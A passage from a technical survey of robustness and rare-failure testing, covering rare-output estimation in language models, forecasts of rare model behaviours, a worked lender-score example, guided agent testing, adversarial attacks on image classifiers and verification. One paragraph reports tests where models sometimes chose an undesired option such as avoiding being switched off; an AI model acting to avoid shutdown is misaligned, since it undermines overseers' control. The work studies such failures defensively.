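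Wu and Hilton built $q$ in two ways. One uses gradients to find tokens that make the output more likely, and raises the probability of each one independently. The other starts from an input and replaces one token at a time, so it can find tokens that produce the output only in combination. With either method, the estimate is zero if the search finds no inputs that produce the output.

Extrapolation from activations avoids this search. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its output. The main version works as follows:

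1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the last set of activations before the output.
2. Split each set into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are uncorrelated across the inputs. Part $a$ lies along a direction that leads to the rare output.
3. Combine the $a$ from every input with the $b$ from every input, which gives $n^2$ artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these that would produce the rare output.

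With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If large values of both tend to occur together, or never occur together, the estimate can be badly wrong.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both kinds of importance sampling beat extrapolation, and all of these methods beat ordinary sampling. They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

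$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. An estimate of zero would score infinity. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An analyst with a real model would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with a score that stays finite at zero, which made this adjustment unnecessary. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate them. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than extrapolation on two of the three models and about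 equally well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, extrapolation did better because it usually erred high. The better method therefore depends on which error matters more to the analyst.

The estimates of the true probabilities are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48 per cent. All these results come from tiny models, random strings and single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu caution that activations reached by a method like theirs may not correspond to any real text.

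Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation. They imagine a model that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that gives a chosen output would be practically impossible, but we could estimate that output's probability by treating the model's outputs as random.

### From hundreds of queries to many thousands

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with full-sized models and realistic prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ that a random answer shows some behaviour, even if no answer has shown it yet. They then use a small set of prompts to forecast the highest $p$ in a much larger set. They assume that, far enough into the tail, the highest probability $p_n$ expected among $n$ prompts follows

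$$-\ln p_n = C n^{-k} .$$

Fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the small set, after a transformation, gives estimates of $C$ and $k$. For example, if the highest probability is about 0.0001 among 100 prompts and 0.001 among 1,000, then $-\ln p_n$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast is 0.0056 for 10,000 prompts and 0.021 for 100,000.

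A behaviour that is unlikely on any single prompt can be likely to appear at least once across many prompts. If each of 200,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the chance of seeing it at least once is 86 per cent.

In one test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With these prompts, the model answered questions with two options, one of which was undesired, such as one that would keep it from being switched off. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the undesired option among 10,000 to 90,000. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The advantage was modest when no prompt in the small set had a probability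 above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

In a larger test on requests that the models should refuse, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34 per cent of them were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, though most of the probabilities were very small.

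The forecasts are based on only ten points, so a different small set can change them considerably. The set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the formula holds. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but a popular service may receive billions of queries a day.

They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar forecast on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30 per cent of the prompts to predict the risk in the other 70 per cent. If the split was random, almost every query had paraphrases in both groups, so success would show that the method can forecast the effect of new wordings of the same queries. A service whose users start asking about new subjects would need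 fresh test prompts.

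## What each method finds on the same model

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts only by running many more prompts. On a small enough function, we can calculate in advance what each method will find and how much work it will take. Suppose a lender's score depends on three inputs, each independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.2 + 0.3x_1 + 0.4\cdot\mathbf{1}[0.40 \le x_2 \le 0.41 \text{ and } x_3 > 0.95]$$

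The lender refuses anyone whose score is above 0.55. Without the last term, the score runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so the lender accepts everyone. The score runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the narrow region where both conditions hold, so the lender refuses everyone there. For example, the lender accepts an applicant with $x_3 = 0.97$ at $x_2 = 0.399$, refuses them at 0.401 and accepts them again at 0.411. This is a glitch with a magnitude of almost 40 under the definition of Chandra and colleagues.

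### Looking for the pocket

The pocket holds $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$ of all inputs, or 0.05 per cent. The linear part of the score has a variance of $0.3^2/12 = 0.0075$. The pocket adds $0.4^2 \times 0.0005 \times 0.9995$, or about 0.00008, which is 1 per cent of the total variance. The first-order Sobol index of $x_1$ is therefore 0.99, and the total indices of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are about 0.01 each.

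With 1,000 base rows, Saltelli's design takes 5,000 runs. For this model, its estimate of a total index has a standard error of about 0.04, even if the analyst first subtracts the mean score, so she could not distinguish an index of 0.01 from zero. But the design has an 86 per cent chance of running the model inside the pocket at least once, so she would probably see a refusal if she looked at the highest of the 5,000 scores.

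The partial dependence curve for $x_2$ rises by $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ inside the pocket, because $x_3$ is too low in 95 per cent of the rows being averaged. A curve computed at 20 evenly spaced values of $x_2$ misses this small rise, because the nearest values, 0.368 and 0.421, lie on either side of the pocket. With 101 values, about 50 of 1,000 individual curves show the full jump of 0.4.

Changing one input at a time from the centre, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), can never reach the pocket, because two inputs must change together to get there. Morris's method changes inputs together, but with the usual levels of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it never sets $x_2$ between 0.40 and 0.41.

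Random draws over the whole input range find the pocket with probability $1 - 0.9995^N$, which reaches 95 per cent at about 5,990 draws. Small perturbations around existing applicants do worse unless one of those applicants is already close to the pocket. Only 0.35 per cent of inputs are in the pocket or within 0.02 of it on both $x_2$ and $x_3$, so an analyst who perturbs the inputs of 100 random applicants has about a 30 per cent chance of including one that is close enough.

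The gradient is (0.3, 0, 0) everywhere except at the pocket's edges, where it does not exist. A gradient search therefore raises $x_1$ to 1, reaches a score of 0.5 and stops. Restarting it from random points helps only when a starting point lands in the pocket, so this amounts to random sampling with more computation. A search that uses only decisions, such as HopSkipJump, can't begin until it has an input that the model refuses, and finding one takes 2,000 random draws on average. From there it can reach the edge of the pocket quickly.

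A designed scenario produces a much higher share of hits if the designer picks the right condition. Fixing $x_3$ at 0.99 raises the share to 1 per cent, so 299 draws are enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, but fixing it at 0.90 lowers the share to zero.

An analyst who can read the model's thresholds can find the pocket for certain. The thresholds 0.40 and 0.41 divide $x_2$ into three segments, and 0.95 divides $x_3$ into two, giving six boxes. The score rises with $x_1$ in every box, so one run at $x_1 = 1$ gives each box's highest score. Five runs return 0.5 and the sixth returns 0.9. Counting boxes, as XCount does, would overstate how common refusals are, because the pocket is one of six boxes but holds only one in 2,000 inputs.

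| Method | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One input at a time from the centre | Any number | Never finds it |
| Morris, four levels | Any number | Never finds it |
| Partial dependence on $x_2$, 20 values, 1,000 rows | 20,000 | Misses it |
| Individual curves for $x_2$, 101 values, 1,000 rows | 101,000 | Full jump on about 50 curves |
| Sobol design, 1,000 base rows | 5,000 | 86% chance of a hit, hidden in the indices |
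| Random draws | 5,990 | 95% chance of a hit |
| Gradient search from random starts | 5,990 searches | 95% chance, all from the starting points |
| Scenario with $x_3 = 0.99$ | 299 | 95% chance of a hit |
| Checking boxes | 6 | Certain |

### Changing the function

This function suits verification, but small changes to it would favour other methods. If the jump occurred whenever $x_2$ was between 0.40 and 0.60, regardless of $x_3$, the first-order index of $x_2$ would be 0.77, and four of the 20 values on the partial dependence curve would show the full jump. Methods that average over inputs would work well in this case because the jump would affect a fifth of the population.

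Gradient search needs the score to have a slope, and its advantage over random sampling is greatest when there are many inputs. Suppose the score is 0.2 plus 0.3 times the average of 3,000 inputs, and scores above 0.40 are refused. Random rows would practically always score within 0.01 of 0.35, so no feasible number of draws would produce a refusal. From a row where every input is 0.5, a single gradient step that adds 0.17 to each input would produce one.

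Extra inputs can also make random sampling less work than checking every box. If the original function had 20 more inputs with ten thresholds each, and their effects were too small to change any decision, the number of boxes would grow from six to about $4 \times 10^{21}$. Random sampling would still need about 5,990 draws, because the pocket would hold the same share of inputs.

A designer's success in finding the pocket depends on suspecting the input values that produce it. Many people would think to test an input near the top of its range. If the pocket instead required $x_3$ to be between 0.50 and 0.55, it would be just as large, but a scenario with an extreme $x_3$ would miss it.

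### Random testing and learned search on the same agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random testing with a guided search on agents already trained by trial and error. One group of agents drove a simulated car on a random track in each run and failed if the car hit a wall. The other group controlled a simulated human body with 21 joint movements, which started each run in a random standing posture, and failed if the body fell.

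The guided search had little information to work with, because each run recorded only success or failure and the final agents rarely failed. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on records from earlier in training, when weaker versions of the same agents failed more often, to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The search draws many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

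The failures of a weaker model would also help an analyst find the pocket, even though no slope leads to it. Suppose an earlier version of the lender's model refused everyone with $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and $x_3$ above 0.5, a region that holds 10 per cent of inputs. An analyst who sampled only from that region would need 598 draws for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the pocket in the current model, a tenth of the original number.

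The guided search needed a median of 5 runs to find a failure in the driving agents, while random testing needed 1,000. For the humanoid agents, the medians were 33 and 110,000. Uesato and colleagues report median speed-ups of 198 times and 3,100 times. The gain in hours was smaller because the predictor also had to be trained. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure in a humanoid agent, while the guided search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes of training.

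Random testing would need over 300,000 runs of a typical humanoid agent to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single failure, which is more runs than the agent's whole training took. When the researchers tried to choose the most reliable of 50 versions, 36 never failed under random testing, so those 36 could not be ranked. The guided method chose a version over three times more reliable than the one random testing would have chosen.

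The predictor can also guide importance sampling to estimate how often an agent fails. The program draws starting conditions in proportion to their ordinary probability times the square root of their predicted failure probability. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence took 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, because an estimate has to cover every way of failing.

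These comparisons come from two simulators, and they depend on the final agents failing in ways that resemble earlier failures. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, usually beat random testing on the humanoid. But it found no failures in one agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and guided estimates in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

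### Scores between the average and the worst case

Random and worst-case tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a range of measures that connects the two:

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[L(f(x+\delta), y)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

At $q = 1$, the measure is the average loss under random perturbation. As $q$ grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit the measure equals the largest loss. Applied to the pocket's contribution to the score instead of a loss, the formula gives $0.4 \times 0.0005^{1/q}$, which is 0.0002 at $q = 1$, 0.19 at $q = 10$ and 0.37 at $q = 100$.

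A plain random sample gives poor estimates when $q$ is high, because it seldom contains the high-loss inputs that matter most. If 500 draws all miss the pocket, which happens 78 per cent of the time, the estimate is zero for every $q$. Rice and colleagues instead use a chain of perturbations that gradually shifts towards those with high losses, and take the geometric mean of the losses along the way. When the loss has a gradient, the chain follows it.

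The tests covered three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 0.03. The plain sample used 500 perturbations per image, and the chain also took 500 steps.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | $q=1{,}000$, plain sample | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 1.22 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 0.76 | 14.24 |
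| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained model has the highest loss at $q = 1$ and by far the lowest at $q = 100$. With plain sampling, the adversarially trained and noise-trained models have almost the same loss even at $q = 1{,}000$, where the chain gives the noise-trained model a loss four times as high. A better formula is therefore of little use without better sampling.

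Plain sampling did much better on perturbations with only a few settings. Rice and colleagues also flipped, rotated, resized and cropped the images. For the ordinary model, the plain estimate at $q = 1{,}000$ was 69 per cent of the highest loss any method found, compared with 7 per cent for pixel changes. This fits the geometry described by Sutton and colleagues and by Ford and colleagues. However, the true worst case for rotations and crops may be higher than anything the chain found.

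Robey and colleagues object that this measure is hard to compute during training and that the value of $q$ has no clear connection to how robust the resulting model is. The second objection also applies to testing, since a developer can explain to a hospital what a flip probability of 1 per cent means, but a loss of 1.49 at $q = 100$ has no plain meaning. The measure is more useful for seeing how quickly a model gets worse as the test moves towards the worst case.

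### Noise and attacks on the same classifiers

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates the two tests through one probability, that a model keeps the right class under random noise. A noise test estimates this probability, while an adversarial search checks whether it is below 1. The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that the difference matters a great deal in practice. The table gives their results for one network design, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The noise columns give the percentage of noisy copies that the model classified correctly, counting only images it got right without noise.

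| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | About 0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |
| Adversarial, aimed at random noise | 86.4 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 44.0 |

With noise of up to 0.03, all four models look stable. For about 90 per cent of the images that the ordinary model got right, it also got at least 99 per cent of the noisy copies right, yet AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Stronger noise separates the models better, but the noise-trained model still gets a fairly high score of 70 per cent. Every adversarially trained version of this network got more than 99 per cent of the copies with the weaker noise right, so a good result under attack is much better evidence of stability under noise than the other way round.

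The choice of attack also matters. One version, trained to do well on the most harmful of its random perturbations, kept 42 per cent accuracy under a ten-step gradient search and 33 per cent with twenty steps. Its accuracy fell to zero under a twenty-step search that used a loss from Carlini and Wagner. Someone who ran only the first search would have ranked this model close to the adversarially trained ones.

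According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of such tests, the most consequential unchecked assumption in the work it covers is that a fixed set of attacks represents safety. New attacks routinely succeed against models that passed tests using older ones, so a developer should treat a good score as provisional.

### Synthetic tests and real photographs

Noise, blur and adversarial examples are artificial changes to existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model's success on images changed in these ways predicts its success on unaltered photographs from new sources. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, several gradient searches and seven tests with real images.

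More accurate models usually do better on every test, so a direct comparison would mostly measure ordinary accuracy. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve through 78 models with ordinary training and used it to predict a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. They call the difference between a model's actual and predicted accuracy its effective robustness. If models that score 80 per cent on the old photographs typically score 72 on the new ones, a model that scores 80 and 75 has an effective robustness of 3 points.

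Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on artificial tests was little help in predicting which ones would do unusually well on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The correlation with effective robustness on the new photographs was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and −0.05 for gradient searches.

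Adversarial searches do reveal something about how models handle natural changes. ImageNetV2 replaces all the photographs, so accuracy on it can fall without any prediction being unstable. Two other tests measure instability much more directly. They take neighbouring video frames, which look nearly the same to a person, and score the model on its worst prediction among them. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. Of all the artificial tests, resistance to small adversarial changes correlated most strongly with stability across frames.

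Even so, adversarial training did not make these models the better choice for video. Among models based on ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ones on the worst frames of the first collection, and 0.7 points less on the second. They varied less than their ordinary accuracy would suggest, but that accuracy was lower to begin with.

Averaging 38 corruptions may hide a few useful ones. Taori and colleagues found that changes in brightness and blur predicted results on new photographs better than most other corruptions, though training on those changes did not produce much effective robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a way to choose sets of corruptions and reports that they predict natural robustness better than the standard sets. A developer with photographs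 from the intended cameras should still test on those directly. The models Taori and colleagues tested all date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for current models.

### Searching the settings of a simulator

A search can also look for natural failures by varying the scene instead of the pixels. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used three-dimensional models of objects in 55 classes, such as caps, pianos and aeroplanes. A program drew each object using nine camera and lighting settings. The search could choose any combination of these settings, whereas a search for a small perturbation has to stay close to an original image.

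The table compares two search methods on two classifiers. Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth surface to the results so far and tries settings where the surface is high or uncertain. Reinforcement learning trains a small network to propose settings that make the classifier fail. Each entry is the average probability, in per cent, that the classifier assigned to the right class.

| Classifier and search | At the start | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps |
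|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Bayesian | 60 | 44 | 30 | 25 |
| AlexNet, reinforcement | 64 | 66 | 19 | 2 |
| ResNet34, Bayesian | 64 | 55 | 48 | 46 |
| ResNet34, reinforcement | 69 | 69 | 39 | 13 |

Random settings would have averaged 60 to 70 per cent, however many images the program drew. After 100 steps the Bayesian search was ahead and reinforcement learning had found nothing, but by 500 steps reinforcement learning was ahead. The comparison may be uneven, because the reinforcement learning search worked in batches of 32. If each step used a full batch, it examined 16,000 images while the Bayesian search examined about 500. The Bayesian search may therefore still be the better choice when images are slow to produce.

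To check that the search finds real weaknesses, Shu and colleagues trained a classifier without any views from far above or below. For cans, the failures the search found formed two large groups, one seen from the top and one from the bottom. As with the face simulator of Ruiz and colleagues, this is good evidence that the method can find a known gap, but the experiment used only one object per class.

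### The methods side by side

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists accuracy under attack, error under corruption, distance to the boundary and insensitivity to noise as separate measures. Each estimates a different quantity, so they can't replace one another. In the table below, a result is positive if the method found a swing or failure and negative if it did not. $P$ is the flip probability, $N$ the number of draws, $m$ the number of inputs and $r$ the number of paths.

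| Method | Access needed | Cost | Quantity estimated | Positive result shows | Negative result shows | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input at a time, Morris | Predictions | $m+1$ or $r(m+1)$ runs | Effect of a chosen step | The input matters at some tested rows | No effect at the tested rows and step sizes | Jumps between levels |
| Sobol indices, partial dependence | Predictions | Thousands of runs or more | Share of variance, average curve | The input matters across the population | The input matters little on average | Rare swings, effects that cancel |
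| Sweep of one field through every threshold | Predictions and thresholds | Hundreds of runs or more per row | Largest swing from one field | An exact swing at a known row | No single-field change to that row causes one | Swings that need two changed fields |
| Random perturbation | Predictions | About $3/P$ runs | Flip probability | A flip, and roughly how common flips are | $P$ is probably below $3/N$ | Rare flips, unrealistic noise |
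| Designed stress test | Predictions | One run per case and severity | Response to a named condition | Failure under that condition | A pass at the tested severities | Conditions nobody chose |
| Gradient search | Gradients | Tens to thousands of runs per input | Upper limit on adversarial distance | An example that anyone can check | This search failed | Flat steps, masked gradients |
| Decision-only search | Predicted labels | Thousands of runs per input | Upper limit on adversarial distance | An example that anyone can check | This search failed | Small pockets |
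| Guided search in a simulator | A simulator, sometimes weaker models | Tens to thousands of runs | Worst result over the settings | A failing scene or starting condition | This search failed | Missing settings, new kinds of failure |
| Verification | The full model | Seconds to hours, or no answer | Whether any permitted input fails | A counterexample | A proof for the stated set | Changes outside the set, computer arithmetic |

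The results in every row except verification also depend on which inputs the analyst starts from. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that removing a single example can change the smallest adversarial distance in a test set, and that even the average depends on how many hard examples the set contains. A difference between two models on one test set may therefore be weak evidence that one is more robust.

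The blind spot about arithmetic matters because the same network can behave very differently on different computers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes digit classifiers deliberately built to do this. One had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Others changed their behaviour depending on the order in which the computer added numbers. Current verifiers, when tested on these networks, did not cover every way the networks could run. Because the faults were planted, the result does not show that ordinary networks often fail like this. A bank that receives a model from an outside supplier should still test it on the computers that will run it.

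### An order of testing

For a model of tabular data, it makes sense to start with cheap tests that find realistic faults, and to leave the expensive ones for faults that the cheap tests can't reach. For a tree ensemble such as the credit model, that suggests this order:

1. Run the scenarios that people already know about, such as missing values, amounts in the wrong units and a recession at several severities.
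2. Take real rows and move one field at a time through every threshold, keeping the largest swing for each row.
3. Change several fields at once at random, using realistic amounts, to estimate how often decisions flip.
4. Use a solver to look for swings that need an unusual combination of fields, with rules that exclude impossible rows.
5. For each swing, count the past customers inside the region or close to it, and decide whether the change in prediction could be right.

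The second step is worth doing early because it finds narrow pockets in few runs. In the lender's function, sweeping $x_2$ reaches the pocket for the 5 per cent of applicants whose $x_3$ is high enough, and sweeping $x_3$ reaches it for the 1 per cent who have the right $x_2$. Sweeping both fields therefore works for about 6 per cent of applicants, so doing it for 49 applicants gives a 95 per cent chance of finding the pocket. At five runs per applicant, this takes 245 runs instead of 5,990.

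The sweep is still practical on a larger model. With 23 fields and 200 thresholds each, it takes 4,623 runs per customer. For the 9,054 customers in Hall's test set, that is about 42 million runs, or three hours at 4,000 rows a second. The sweep would miss a pocket that required three unusual values, unless some customer already had two of them. The solver in the fourth step is meant to find such pockets. A neural network's inputs have no thresholds, so the analyst can use a fine grid for the sweep and a constrained search such as CAA in place of the solver.

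This list omits Sobol indices. They are useful for explaining which fields matter across all customers, but estimating them with 5,000 runs of the lender's function would give an index near zero for both fields that cause the swing.

For an image model, the number of inputs changes the order. Checking one pixel at a time would find little, and small random noise would pass almost any model. A reasonable sequence is:

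1. Test on photographs and short video clips from the cameras that will supply the images, and count how often the label changes between neighbouring frames.
2. Apply graded corruptions that match the conditions of use, and repeat the test on several retrained copies, since underspecification can make them differ.
3. Increase random noise until about one copy in a hundred changes class, and use Ford and colleagues' formula for a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary.
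4. Run AutoAttack and a decision-only search, then repeat them with a very large budget to check that the searches themselves work.
5. If a simulator exists, search over viewpoint and lighting.
6. Try verification if the network is small enough, or randomised smoothing if a guarantee for a majority vote is acceptable.

The fourth step should come first if outsiders can edit the image files, because a developer who starts with noise could easily stop too soon. If the images come straight from a camera that nobody can tamper with, a failure on neighbouring video frames is more urgent than an adversarial example, because it will happen without anyone looking for it.
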